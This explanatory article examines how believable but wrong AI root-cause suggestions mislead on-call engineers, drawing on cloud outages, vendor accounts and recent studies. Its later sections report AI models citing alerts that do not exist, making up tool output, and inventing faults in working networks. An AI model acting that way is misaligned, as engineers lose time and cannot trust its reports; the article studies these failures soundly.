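# How believable but wrong AI root-cause suggestions mislead on-call engineers during cloud incidents

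## How a cloud incident is diagnosed and where the AI suggestion enters

Cloud services, such as email, file storage, payment pages and the databases behind other companies' apps, are programs that run on large fleets of shared servers and that customers reach over the internet. An incident is an unplanned interruption or degradation of such a service that requires a response. The on-call engineer, who is on duty to answer alerts and restore the service at any hour, usually responds. Part of the work is finding the root cause, the fault that started the failure.

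In the last few years, language models have begun to help with diagnosis. During an incident, the engineer receives a root-cause suggestion, a short AI-generated text that names a likely fault and often proposes a fix. Some suggestions are right and save time, but others are wrong and read just like the right ones. An engineer who follows a wrong suggestion may spend the outage trying to repair a component that had not failed.

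Companies judge their response to an incident by restoration time, the time from the start of the incident until users have working service again. Its average is usually called MTTR. Much of that time is spent diagnosing the problem. Snowflake's *Troubleshoot Incidents Faster by Giving Your AI SRE Unified Telemetry* (2026) reports that a complex incident among customers of the company's monitoring product, Observe, takes 10 minutes to detect, 120 to investigate and 15 to remediate. Snowflake has an interest in these figures because it sells an AI tool for this work, but they suggest why so many builders of such tools focus on diagnosis.

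### One incident from alert to review

Engineers divide an incident into stages. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), an early paper on AI suggestions, lists detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) leaves out triage and adds a postmortem, the written review afterwards. A failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other firms' websites, went through all five stages in one day. The times below are in UTC and come from *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), the account that Cloudflare's chief executive published the same day.

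At 11:05 Cloudflare changed some permissions in a database. Customers' requests began to fail at 11:28, an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers started to investigate a minute later. At this stage, an alert gives them a symptom, such as failing pages or slow responses. Google's *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, advises teams to alert on what customers experience and generally to avoid alerts on a system's internal behaviour, which correspond poorly to the harm to users. The engineer therefore begins with a fair description of the harm but little information about its cause.

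Engineers then triage the incident, deciding how severe it is and who should work on it. Cloudflare opened an incident call at 11:35. In a company with many services, an incident can go to the wrong team at first. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 90.7% of the incidents detected by monitoring systems went to the correct team at the first attempt. Of the incidents that people detected in generative AI services, 14.3% were reassigned.

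The next step is diagnosis, which Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* describes as a loop. The engineer looks at the telemetry (the logs, metrics and request traces that a running system records about itself), thinks of possible causes, and tests them by comparing each with the observed state of the system or by making a controlled change and watching the result. Cloudflare's team started in the wrong place because the first visible trouble was in Workers KV, a data store that other Cloudflare products use. They tried to restore it by manipulating traffic and limiting accounts. Some also suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with requests.

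Their reasons were that the network kept recovering for a while and then failing again, which is very unusual for an internal error, and that Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside Cloudflare's own infrastructure, went down at the same time. The status page outage was a coincidence. The fault itself caused the brief recoveries, because a query rebuilt a configuration file every five minutes, and the file was bad only when the query ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions.

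Mitigation is any action that stops the harm to users, whether or not the cause is known. The first one to make a real difference came at 13:05, when engineers reduced errors by making Workers KV and a login product called Access fall back to an older version of the core proxy, the program that handles requests on Cloudflare's network. The team was not confident that the configuration file was the trigger until 13:37, about two hours after the investigation began. At 14:24 they stopped the bad file from spreading, and by 14:30 they had replaced it with a good copy and most services were working. Full restoration took until 17:06, partly because other services had entered a bad state and needed a restart. Prince's account is the review, the last stage, and ends with a list of repairs, including stricter checks on configuration files that Cloudflare generates for itself.

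### Symptoms, root causes and contributing causes

Cloudflare's fault was far from where anyone first saw it. The database permission change made a query return duplicate rows, which pushed a file that the bot-detection module reads past the module's limit of 200 entries. The module crashed, the proxy around it returned errors, and Workers KV failed because its requests pass through that proxy. An engineer looking at failed logins in Access, which depends on both the proxy and Workers KV, had to trace the failure back through several steps to reach the permission change.

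This is common in systems whose services call one another, because a service that depends on a broken one tends to break too, and its alarm may go off first. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says a single root cause can generate alerts across different services and monitoring tools. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for open-source cloud software, published a similar observation in *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026), a write-up of a discussion among site reliability engineers (SREs), the people who keep such systems running. The write-up reports that the answer is rarely in the part of the system an engineer is looking at.

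Engineers can often restore a service without diagnosing the cause. Undoing the last release, moving traffic to healthy servers or switching off a failing feature may be enough. Google tells its engineers to ignore the instinct to look for the root cause first in a major outage, and compares them with pilots, whose first duty in an emergency is to fly the aeroplane.

But a mitigation that misses the cause may not hold. On 12 November 2026, Outlook and much of the rest of Microsoft 365 went down. Daily Maverick's *Microsoft scrambles as Outlook inbox goes dark* (2026) recounted that Microsoft first blamed load, then found that demand had not surged and that servers had dropped out, and next pointed to the component that processes server health. Microsoft announced that the restored servers were stable, but a couple of hours later it admitted that they could stop responding again once traffic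 reached them.

ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) relayed the eventual three-part explanation from the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna. A software defect had been on the gateway servers since July, unnoticed and harmless for more than three months. About 15 hours before the outage, a routine failover moved Teams traffic onto those servers. Nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was also out of service for an unrelated reason, but this shortfall had no effect by itself. Each of these was a contributing cause, a condition that helped cause the failure but was not enough to cause it alone. Google notes more generally that several factors may cause a failure only in combination.

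People still speak of "the" root cause, and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft's post-incident report traced the problem to the dormant defect. A suggestion that named only the Teams failover would have been correct but incomplete, and engineers who acted on it alone would have left the defect in place.

### Two kinds of AI aid

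The AI suggestion enters at the diagnosis stage, as a ready-made guess in the loop that Google describes. Two sorts of system produce it.

The older kind works from text. When a new incident arrives, a search program finds the past incidents with the most similar descriptions, along with the causes that engineers recorded for them. A language model uses these records and the new description to write a probable cause. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps* proposed in January 2023 that models of the GPT-3 generation could draw on historical incident data to recommend causes and fixes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) worked with several such predictors in *PACE-LM*, a paper from Microsoft and the University of Illinois. Some received the three most similar past incidents, others as many as would fit into a fixed length, and each had to answer in at most 200 tokens (words or pieces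 of words), or about a paragraph. Such a model has only a written description of the symptom and records of other failures, and does not look at the running system. Research on this approach continues with *CloudIR-Bench*, in which Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) test language models on incident reports from five cloud-based systems.

The newer kind is the investigation agent, a language model that queries telemetry and other tools in steps before it proposes a cause. A support ticket, an alarm or an engineer can start Amazon's version, DevOps Agent. According to AWS, it then plans an investigation, collects findings, determines a root cause and offers to draw up a mitigation plan. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* lists metrics, logs, traces, code changes and deployment history as the data the agent analyses. The agent also groups alarms that seem to come from one event, and an operator who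 disagrees can separate them.

Engineers at the company STCLab wrote for CNCF (2026) that every alert required the same manual checks across several tools, which took fifteen to twenty minutes. They wanted this first pass to run automatically and appear in the same thread as the alert in the chat program Slack, and they chose HolmesGPT, an open-source agent that lets the model decide what to investigate. A team may not need a dedicated product. CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026) says that general coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can already investigate problems in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. A new product from the company NeuBird AI goes much further. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reported that it makes the agent the incident commander,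 who coordinates the whole response, and brings humans in when it needs their judgment.

AI diagnosis is already common. The monitoring company Splunk surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries and found that 62% frequently rely on AI agents to work out why their systems broke, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026). More than half have no way to measure whether the agents are right. In an incident management survey reported in April by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026), 74% of executives said their organizations were actively using AI for such problems, compared with 39% of engineers. The engineers' lower figure deserves some weight because they are closer to the work, although this survey and Splunk's asked different questions half a year apart.

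### Follow, check or ignore

In an example from AWS, an alarm goes off because a service is returning too many errors. Less than five minutes later, an AI agent posts a diagnosis in Slack. It attributes the errors to a recent code release that led the DynamoDB database to throttle writes, or refuse some of them because they were arriving too fast. The agent identifies the commit (the exact code change at fault) and recommends either more database capacity or a rollback to the previous version. The suggestion in this vendor demonstration is right, but a message with the wrong commit would look much the same.

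The engineer can follow the suggestion and roll the release back, ignore it, or check it first, for instance by seeing whether the throttling really began after that release. Checking has a verification cost, the time and effort an engineer needs to find out whether a suggestion is right. Help Net Security reports that this is also called the "verification tax". Users may be without service while the engineer checks.

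Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that trusting the model blindly is risky, but ignoring all of its predictions means giving up the benefit of the correct ones. The predictions are "usually correct-looking", and cloud services are so complex that engineers cannot tell at first sight, from their own knowledge, whether a given one is right. An engineer who believes a wrong prediction takes longer to resolve the incident and restore the service. Even the best predictor in the paper was wrong more often than it was right.

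Zhang and colleagues give the example of a service whose machines fail when they try to upgrade their operating system. Each machine comes up healthy, reboots, and becomes unreachable. The model suggested that outdated firmware, the low-level software built into a machine, conflicted with the new system, and recommended upgrading the firmware. The real cause was a bug in how the operating system assigns processors to numbered groups, which corrupted its own records during startup. The firmware explanation is specific, fits every symptom in the report, and comes with a clear instruction, but it would have led the engineers further from the fault. Zhang and colleagues wanted to attach a confidence score to each suggestion as a warning.

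They were writing about models that read incident descriptions. The engineers in CNCF's 2026 discussion were talking about investigation agents, including some that confidently fix the wrong thing. According to the write-up, agents that work from fragmented information make plausible errors that survive review.

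## Four views of how serious the problem is

Most people who work with AI diagnosis accept that it can be both convincing and wrong. They disagree about how much damage this does and what is to blame, and most of their arguments fit one of four views. Some people hold two of these views, and many have a commercial interest in the debate.

### Believable errors are the main obstacle

Zhang and colleagues base their case mostly on how hard it is to recognize when a model has hallucinated, or made something up. A tool that is often wrong is still worth having if engineers know which suggestions to discard. Otherwise, checking them takes up the time the tool should have saved.

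A second language model cannot sort good suggestions from bad by common sense alone, because nothing obvious in an incident description points to the cause. Zhang and colleagues thought it would need records of similar incidents and their causes. They also wanted the warning to come from outside the diagnostic model, because companies use different models for different services and replace them over time, and because OpenAI did not disclose the probabilities behind each answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

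Their confidence score therefore comes from a separate program and is meant to be well calibrated, which means that 80% of the suggestions rated 80% likely should be correct. Five of the six authors worked at Microsoft, which runs a large cloud and sells an AI diagnosis product, Azure SRE Agent.

Their complaint persists, although the models they tested have since been superseded. In *Dear researchers*, an open letter to academics, reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) describes AI diagnoses as hit-and-miss and finds it difficult to tell from the output how much to trust them. Eddie Redick (2026), in *Human Factors in the Age of AI Ops*, reports seeing engineers waste outage minutes on false positives "countless times". This is testimony rather than measurement, but it is consistent with the other accounts.

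In his conference talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, J. Paul Reed suggested one reason people find the output hard to judge. When a colleague proposes a cause, their tone of voice shows how sure they are, but an AI message sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Reed manages incident operations at Chime, a financial company that uses such tools but does not sell them.

### The suggestions help on balance

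Tool builders and many users treat a suggestion as a lead to check. They reason that an engineer loses a few minutes on a bad lead but can save an hour with a good one.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* is the fullest account of this kind from inside a company. Its main author, Sachin Malhotra, works on continuous integration (CI), the system that builds and tests the company's code changes. One evening at ten, a colleague told him that roughly 44 tests on a new service were not running. Malhotra asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the team's Slack channel. Claude found that the tests had disappeared that morning, when a feature flag (a setting that switches part of a program on or off without a new release) was turned on. It also found that the flag was safe to switch back, and the colleague did so. Three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. An investigation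 like this would once have taken Malhotra an hour.

Claude has been the first responder to CI failures at Anthropic for several months. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the fastest cases it names the root cause within 4 minutes. One copy of the model sends others to follow separate leads through the logs, metrics and code, then combines their findings. Claude starts each investigation from a file of lessons it wrote after earlier incidents. One lesson is about Malhotra, who drew a conclusion from a configuration file before checking the metrics.

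Malhotra concedes that Claude does not always get it right the first time, but says that engineers can redirect an investigation while it runs and that the on-call engineer reviews a code fix before deploying it. He does not say how many of its first reports were wrong, so his account is better evidence of speed than of accuracy. The stakes are also low, because a CI failure delays Anthropic's own engineers without interrupting customers' service, and a flag is easy to switch back. Anthropic sells the product that Malhotra describes, and the article includes instructions for setting it up.

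Google has evidence from a wider range of incidents. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a feature that gives the engineer a single credible lead on the cause and steps for verifying it. Google compared incidents with and without the feature and found that it cut the average time to mitigation by 10%. This average should already include the time engineers lost on wrong leads, so it is the strongest support for this view, although Google too sells cloud services and AI models. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* is a single success story from a monitoring vendor. While the company's engineers were reverting releases and restarting clusters, its AI assistant, running in the background, correctly identified the part of the service that was probably to blame.

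Hochstein is not enthusiastic about these tools, but he gives a good argument for them. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, he worries more about AI-written reviews, where an error may never be discovered. During a live incident, the suggestion either helps restore the service or it does not, and "Nature is the ultimate arbiter". He also points out that engineers undo recent changes on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging.

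But testing a suggested cause by trying a fix takes time. An engineer who rolls back the wrong release learns of the mistake only after the rollback, while customers are still waiting. The result can also mislead. During Cloudflare's outage, an engineer who had just tried a useless fix might have mistaken one of the network's brief recoveries for success.

### Better models and better data will shrink the errors

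Nikolay Sivko (2026) writes in *The hard part of AI root cause analysis* that when an AI diagnosis fails, the model usually never had the data it needed, but people wrongly conclude that language models cannot diagnose. He separates the model's job of reasoning, which is connecting the facts it has into a single explanation, from the job of what he calls the harness, the software around the model that determines which facts it gets.

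Sivko tested the reasoning alone by giving 11 models the same prepared summary of one failure. A tool that deliberately injects faults was delaying network traffic between a service and its database. The delay made the database itself look slow, because the database counts the time it takes to send an answer as part of the query. The summary also listed the fault-injection experiment, and ten models identified it as the cause, though some of them proposed an incomplete fix and one proposed a command that would not have run. The eleventh blamed the database and suggested giving it more capacity. Sivko concludes that the reasoning is "basically solved" and that the hard part is preparing the right data.

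He admits that one incident is not a benchmark. His company, Coroot, sells the kind of data preparation he recommends, and its software had already done much of the investigation before any model received the case. His result is still evidence against the idea that language models cannot distinguish a cause from its effects, but it doesn't show how often a company can assemble such a summary during a real outage. CNCF's advice to give an existing agent more context before shopping for a new one is based on a similar view of the problem.

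Birol Yildiz, chief executive of the on-call software company ilert, expects rapid progress. In SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026), he contrasted his company's agent with the older approach of writing steps for every possible failure in advance. An agent can investigate a failure that nobody wrote steps for. In DevSecOps Talks' *AI SRE and the End of 3 AM On-Call*, he predicted that by the end of 2026 companies would page an engineer only when the agent could not resolve the incident.

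That deadline is now weeks away, and the prediction looks premature. In June, Hochstein wrote that these tools had not caught on the way AI coding tools had, and that it was still unclear how well they worked in practice. Some vendors already sell something close to what Yildiz described, such as NeuBird's AI incident commander.

### AI should gather evidence and people should judge causes

Alex Palcuie's job is to keep Claude running. Since January 2026, he has turned to Claude before his monitoring dashboards when something breaks. But in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London in March, he said that Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents, and that if it could, his team might not need to hire so many people.

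Palcuie explained the gap with a scheme that a US Air Force colonel devised for fighter pilots, who repeatedly observe, orient themselves (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. He considers Claude superhuman at observing because it can query every data source at once and read logs without fatigue, but he does not trust it to work out what the observations mean.

Palcuie's best story is from New Year's Eve, when requests to one of Anthropic's models began failing with internal errors. He asked Claude to investigate. Claude had notes he had written for it on how a request travels through the system, and a company file on the most important data tables. It traced the errors to the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks without trouble, so Claude opened some of the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were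 sending them, and all had started that night. Another query found roughly 4,000 accounts from the same period with the same email template and provider. They had signed up at nine a minute, and about 3,800 had not yet sent a request. Claude told Palcuie that this was fraud and that he should stop looking at the errors.

Palcuie would have looked only at the errors and filed a bug for the team that owns the code. He would not have paged the account-abuse team on a holiday. He tells the story to show how well Claude observes, but "this is fraud" is an interpretation, and one that an experienced engineer would have missed. Observation and interpretation are harder to separate than his scheme suggests.

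But Palcuie also reports that Claude keeps mistaking a lost cache for a shortage of servers, however often he corrects it, and he worries that a new colleague would believe it. He still has Claude list the recent changes that might explain an incident, as long as someone stops it from claiming to have found the root cause. If a rollback is easy, he would try it and see whether the errors stop. His doubts are more credible than his praise because he works for the company that sells Claude.

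Fred Hebert, a reliability engineer, had argued for a similar division of work a year earlier, in *AI* (2025), on his blog My bad opinions. He asks buyers to consider how a tool affects its user's perspective. Some tools help people look at the world more effectively, others tell them where to look, and others tell them what to do or force them to do it. Hebert argues that as a tool moves from offering information to making assertions, the engineer starts to see the system only through the tool and takes on its blind spots. The engineer is left to watch the AI and approve its work, which people do badly. Hebert compares this to a self-driving car that usually drives well, so its driver stops monitoring it.

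Hebert also refuses to count on better models. He writes that a tool for a live system has to work now, and that if AI ever becomes better than all of a company's engineers, the company can adopt it then. He notes that tests of medical AI often use a patient's chart, where someone else has already recorded most of the relevant observations. The same objection applies to Sivko's prepared summary. Hebert first wrote the post for his employer, Honeycomb, which sells tools that engineers use to examine their systems for themselves. The company promotes related ideas in a session by Nash, Kerr and Hebert, *Humans, Observability, and AI*.

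Reed traces this argument to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge suggested that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on its human operator, whose skills fade from lack of use. The researcher Mica Endsley recently extended the idea, Reed adds, arguing that the more capable an AI is, the worse people become at making up for its shortcomings. If Endsley is right, better models would make wrong suggestions rarer but leave engineers less ready for the ones that remain. Reed also cites an experiment in which misleading AI predictions harmed nurses' performance more than correct ones improved it. He says he doesn't hate AI, and recommends using it to collect data and direct people's attention.

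Similar worries came up in a discussion among Chime, Uptime Labs and Rootly that InfoQ (2026) reported in August. Its central paradox was that as AI takes over routine failures, human expertise matters more in unfamiliar ones. Rootly itself sells an AI diagnosis tool.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google disagree with Hebert about manual skills. They call it counterproductive to preserve skills that cannot keep pace with the volume of AI-written code, and want engineers to design the limits within which agents act. Yet their alert tool works much as Hebert might have wanted. It gathers facts for about two minutes and links each finding to its source, and they want it to avoid speculative conclusions.

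Hochstein shares this view with a reservation, because he cares less about whether a human or a machine does the judging. In *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026), a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, he argues that any lone investigator will sometimes fixate on one hypothesis. His defence is to have somebody with a different perspective ask how the team knows that the problem isn't something else. Another AI could do this, and he expects agents to be an effective addition to a response team, but he sees no tool that coordinates the team.

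Hochstein is gloomier about the hardest incidents, which arise from unexpected interactions between components. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps* (2026) explains that software companies divide their systems so that no engineer has to understand the whole. When the whole breaks, the responders have to piece that understanding together from what each of them knows. Hochstein reasons that if the best humans struggle with this, AIs will too. That doesn't follow, because in the fraud case Claude connected server errors, source code and sign-up records faster than any person could have. Palcuie gives a better reason for caution, which is that some of the necessary knowledge, such as why a team never tested its backup database, exists only in people's heads.

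Palcuie does not expect his division of work to last. He showed a chart from METR, an organization that evaluates AI capabilities, of exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, and he hopes models will take over the routine rollbacks. His disagreement with people who expect better models to solve the problem is therefore mostly about when that will happen. Hebert and Reed, by contrast, think that handing the judgement over to a model does harm even when the model is good.

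### The questions on which the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and evidence could settle it.

1. Why do wrong causes look right? If the model usually lacks data, as Sivko believes, better telemetry should cure most of the errors. Palcuie's experience is that Claude can have the right graph in front of it and still misread it.
2. How often are suggestions wrong in real incidents, and how fast is the rate falling as models improve?
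3. Do engineers notice? Anthropic and Google rely on people to catch a bad lead, while Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so at first sight.
4. Does the time that good suggestions save exceed the time that bad ones waste? The answer could differ between routine failures and the rare, unfamiliar ones that Reed and Hochstein worry about.
5. Can a confidence score separate right suggestions from wrong ones well enough for an engineer to act on it at three in the morning?
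6. Do engineers diagnose better when the AI gives them evidence and leaves the conclusion to them, or do they lose more from the missing hint than they gain?

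## Why a wrong root cause can look correct

A wrong suggestion often describes the real symptom, names components that exist and cites measurements that the engineer can look up. The mistake is in the link between the suggested cause and the symptom, which models get wrong in several ways.

### A real symptom with a false cause attached

On 18 July 2022, Google Cloud and Google Workspace customers could not attach files to their support cases for five and a half hours. A configuration change to a load balancer, the system that distributes requests among servers, had made the upload service unreachable. When Tran and colleagues gave a language model a summary of this incident, the model's answer was that file upload had failed in the Admin Console, probably because of a problem with the backend service, API or database that handles uploads.

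The first half of the answer is true, but it only repeats the symptom. The second half lists parts that almost any upload feature has, and misses the load balancer. Tran and colleagues explain that engineers often write a root cause in the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the fault. The incident summary already contains A, so the model can copy A but has to infer B.

In this test, the model could not have known B, because the researchers had removed the sentences that revealed the cause and the model could not query telemetry. It could have replied that the summary didn't contain enough information, but models rarely do that. Tran and colleagues checked 375 answers by hand, from GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), and judged 276 wrong. The model had declined to name a cause in only 16 of those 276.

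Vagueness is also an unreliable warning sign, because 90 of the 99 correct answers lacked detail and only 7 matched the real cause precisely. The upload answer scored well on automatic measures that count the words a prediction shares with the true explanation, because both mentioned file uploads and users.

### A common cause for an uncommon fault

The firmware suggestion that Zhang and colleagues describe was specific, so it gave the engineer more to act on than a vague one would have. The processor-group bug it missed was obscure. One function could add an unregistered set of processors to a group that the operating system had already registered. A second function did not allow for this, so it registered the group again and renumbered every set of processors in it, which corrupted the records.

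Nothing in the incident description pointed to old firmware. It is a familiar explanation for a failed upgrade, so a model trained on accounts of many such failures will tend to suggest it. Suggesting familiar causes is reasonable on average, but it fails on rare faults, whose causes the engineer is also least likely to know. The failure occurred consistently on the engineers' test machines, so they could have tested the idea by updating the firmware on one of them and rebooting it. The suggestion included no such test and described the firmware upgrade as essential.

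Many symptoms have several common causes. *Diviner* (2026), a paper on diagnosis in large-scale infrastructure, describes a class of real incidents in which servers that run AI models suddenly rejected more requests and their processes kept terminating. The cause could be a failing upstream service, test activity or a change in traffic, a new software version or configuration, or requests that the server could not handle. Each required different evidence and a different fix. A model given only the symptom can do little better than pick the most common cause.

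The text-based systems depend on records of past incidents, which can help but can also bias the model towards an old answer. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) tested this by adding one solved incident to a small language model's prompt as an example. When the example had the same faulty component as the new incident, correct first answers rose from 16% to 56%. Masking the component names in the example reduced the figure to 21%, so much of the gain came from copying. When the example had a different cause, the model repeated the example's component in 44% of its answers and was right in only 9%. A larger model may copy less, but a copied cause is particularly believable because it did cause an earlier incident.

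### A coincidence read as a cause

Some wrong suggestions begin with a correct observation about the telemetry. The best example is Claude mistaking a lost cache for a shortage of servers, an error Palcuie keeps correcting. The way a language model produces text helps explain why this mistake is easy to make.

The model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. For every token it computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that it needs again for each later token. Because these lists do not change, the server saves them in the key-value cache. The server first processes the whole prompt in one pass, which takes a lot of computation and fills the cache. Adding each new token then takes comparatively little work.

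The cache can take up gigabytes and breaks easily. If a server loses it partway through a conversation of 50,000 tokens, it has to process all of them again before it can write the next one. When many conversations lose their caches together, the servers must suddenly reprocess many prompts, even if customers are asking for no more than before. Nobody has set aside computing power for this extra work, so requests begin to fail. On Palcuie's graph, requests roughly double when the errors appear, and later both drop together.

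Given this graph, Claude answers that request volume has increased and the service needs more servers. The extra load is real, but the lost cache caused it. Adding servers might reduce the errors for a while, which would seem to confirm the diagnosis even though the cache was still broken. Palcuie has corrected Claude six or seven times. He finds that with the correction in its instructions, Claude handles this case but still confuses correlation with causation in the other 99 cases. He admits that people do this too, and that engineers who see two lines move together readily blame the latest release.

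Timestamps expose some errors of this kind. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), by Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, gives an example in which a model attributed memory and disk anomalies that began at 12:15 to a database backup that started at 12:20. The lost cache is harder to catch because the requests and errors rise at the same moment. An engineer would have to check whether customers were sending more new prompts, which would suggest that demand had grown, or whether the number of new prompts was flat while reprocessing grew, which would suggest that the cache had failed.

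Models seem particularly weak at this step. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) had seven language models run experiments on simulated biological systems, each with a hidden fault to find and repair. In 91% of the relevant sessions, the models came across evidence that distinguished the competing causes, but they still often named the wrong one. They could interpret a decisive result when the researchers spelled out the comparison, but they struggled to predict what an experiment would show under each possible cause. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired every organism but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Biology differs greatly from cloud operations, but the result weakens Hochstein's argument that a live incident soon reveals whether a suggestion was right, because a fix can work even when the explanation behind it is false.

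### Blaming the component that raised the alarm

The first component to show trouble is often affected by a failure elsewhere, as Workers KV was in Cloudflare's outage. In another example from Riddell and colleagues, a web service's log records an error in a downstream service (one that it calls), but the model concludes that the web service is the root cause. One of the 11 models in Sivko's test made a similar mistake when it identified the slow database as the cause and missed the network delay.

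A component can also look like the root cause because its measurements are noisy. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which a disk fault slowed a storage node. The fault was visible only as slow responses in the services that depended on that node. The agent blamed an advertising service whose measurements are always irregular, and never looked at the storage layer. Comparing the service's measurements with those from a healthy period would have shown that the noise was normal.

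The faulty component may also produce the fewest logs, because a program stops writing them when it crashes. An agent that treats a lack of logs as a sign that a component is working will rule out the faulty one.

*Fault-Free Profiles* found that in 487 of 640 runs (76%), the small model examined several candidates and then justified its final choice by a large anomaly score, which shows how far a component's measurements had strayed from normal. In one run, it identified a possible problem upstream of a group of web servers but still chose one of those servers. Relying on anomaly scores persists as a shortcut because it often works. One system that the paper examined ranked the component with the most anomalous metrics first 72% of the time. It was right in 83% of the incidents where that component was the cause, and in none of the others.

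Some agents will name a cause even when nothing has failed. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) gave three agents support tickets that reported faults in computer networks that were working properly. The agents disproved the reported symptom, but some then kept probing until they found a real, harmless condition and presented it as the root cause. The three agents reported a fault in 11%, 16% and 24% of the runs they answered. The agent with extra diagnostic skills had the highest rate, and its reasoning on these cases was also the best grounded in evidence. An engineer who looks up the condition in such a report will find that it exists, so this check alone will not expose the error.

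### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In his advice on incident reviews, which Claude drafts for his team, Palcuie gives the example of an untested backup database. If the team doesn't explain why it wasn't tested, Claude might report the missing test as a simple oversight, when the people involved know that a constraint made testing impossible and better explains the failure.

In Palcuie's experience, the draft is readable, convincing and about 80% of the way to a finished review. He asks colleagues not to share a draft before a person has reviewed it, because he has seen the truth get lost as unchecked documents spread through a company. A wrong cause in one review can also become evidence for a suggestion in a later incident, because a system that retrieves past incidents treats their recorded causes as correct. Palcuie's team now tells Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it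 is uncertain, and people must resolve every to-do before the review becomes official.

An AI can be given some of this knowledge. Palcuie's notes on the path of a request helped Claude uncover the New Year's Eve fraud, and an agent can learn from old telemetry which services are always noisy. The reasons behind old decisions are harder to provide, because nobody knows which will matter until something breaks.

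### Sixteen reasoning failures

Riddell and colleagues tried to measure how often models reason badly about incidents and which mistakes matter most. Other studies had tested whole AI systems, in which a wrong answer might come from a failed database query or a confused exchange between agents. To isolate the reasoning, Riddell and colleagues turned the raw telemetry into a list of alerts and mapped the cloud system's components and their connections themselves. Each incident had exactly one fault.

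The model had to propose three causes in order of likelihood. For each, it had to name the faulty component and the type of fault, trace a path through the map from the fault to the symptoms, and justify the choice. It worked by answering in a single pass with all the information provided at once, investigating step by step with simple tools, or writing a plan and then carrying it out.

The study used six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Command R+ families, with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters. The incidents came from two public datasets, one with 152 faults in a system of 24 components and the other with 148 faults in an online shop with 60 components and many more types of fault. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time.

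An answer counted as correct if one of the three proposals had both the right component and the right type of fault. The best result was 36% on the smaller system, compared with 6% for random guessing, and 9% on the online shop, compared with 0.4%. The models were therefore using information from the alerts, although most of their answers were wrong.

Investigating step by step rarely made the answers more accurate, but it could make them look better supported. On the online shop, Llama 3.3 gave at least one path that existed on the map in 45% of its single-pass answers and 73% of its step-by-step ones, while its accuracy stayed at about 2%. An engineer who checked such a path would find that every connection in it was real.

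The researchers identified 16 types of reasoning failure in a sample of 170 outputs. They then used GPT-5, which was not one of the models tested, to look for these failures in 3,073 records of the models' reasoning. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of GPT-5's judgments and found them reliable.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| **General reasoning** | |
| Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert, log or measurement that does not exist |
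| Wrong order in time | Names a cause that came after its effect |
| Unsupported cause | Claims a link that neither the alerts nor the map supports |
| Insufficient evidence | Rests a specific claim on weak or unspecific signs |
| Anchoring | Settles on one explanation early and neglects the others |
| Invalid inference | Commits a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalization |
| Contradiction | Makes two statements that cannot both be true |
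| **Diagnosis** | |
| Misread metric | Takes falling memory use as a sign of high memory use |
| Confused source | Blames the component that reported the symptom |
| False precision | Blames one copy of a service without evidence specific to that copy |
| Arbitrary evidence | Follows some alerts and skips earlier or more numerous ones |
| **Procedure** | |
| Failure to update | Keeps a claim after later evidence contradicts it |
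| Pretended results | Makes up the output of a tool and treats it as fact |
| Excessive speculation | Theorizes at length when it could have checked |
| Stalling | Repeats its plans without making progress |
| Arithmetic error | Miscalculates a number that affects the conclusion |

The average record contained about five of these failures. The most common were unsupported claims, including invented evidence and causes that came after their effects.

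Anchoring, stalling, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update were the clearest signs of a wrong answer. When one of these four failures was present, the chance of a correct answer was at least 15 percentage points lower, and at least 45% lower in relative terms. For example, a model that was right in 40% of runs without the failure would be right in at most 22% of runs with it. These are associations, and a hard incident could cause both the failure and the wrong answer.

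Three of the four concern evidence or explanations that the model passed over. An engineer who sees only the finished suggestion cannot easily notice these omissions, because the text presents the evidence for the chosen cause and leaves out the alternatives. Invented evidence is easier to catch, since the engineer can search for a cited alert and find that it isn't there.

Blaming the component that reported the symptom seemed to correlate with correct answers, but this is an artefact of the scoring method. The researchers marked a run as correct if any of its three proposed causes was right, and as flawed if any of them made this mistake. A model that had found the true cause still had to propose two more, which were often weak.

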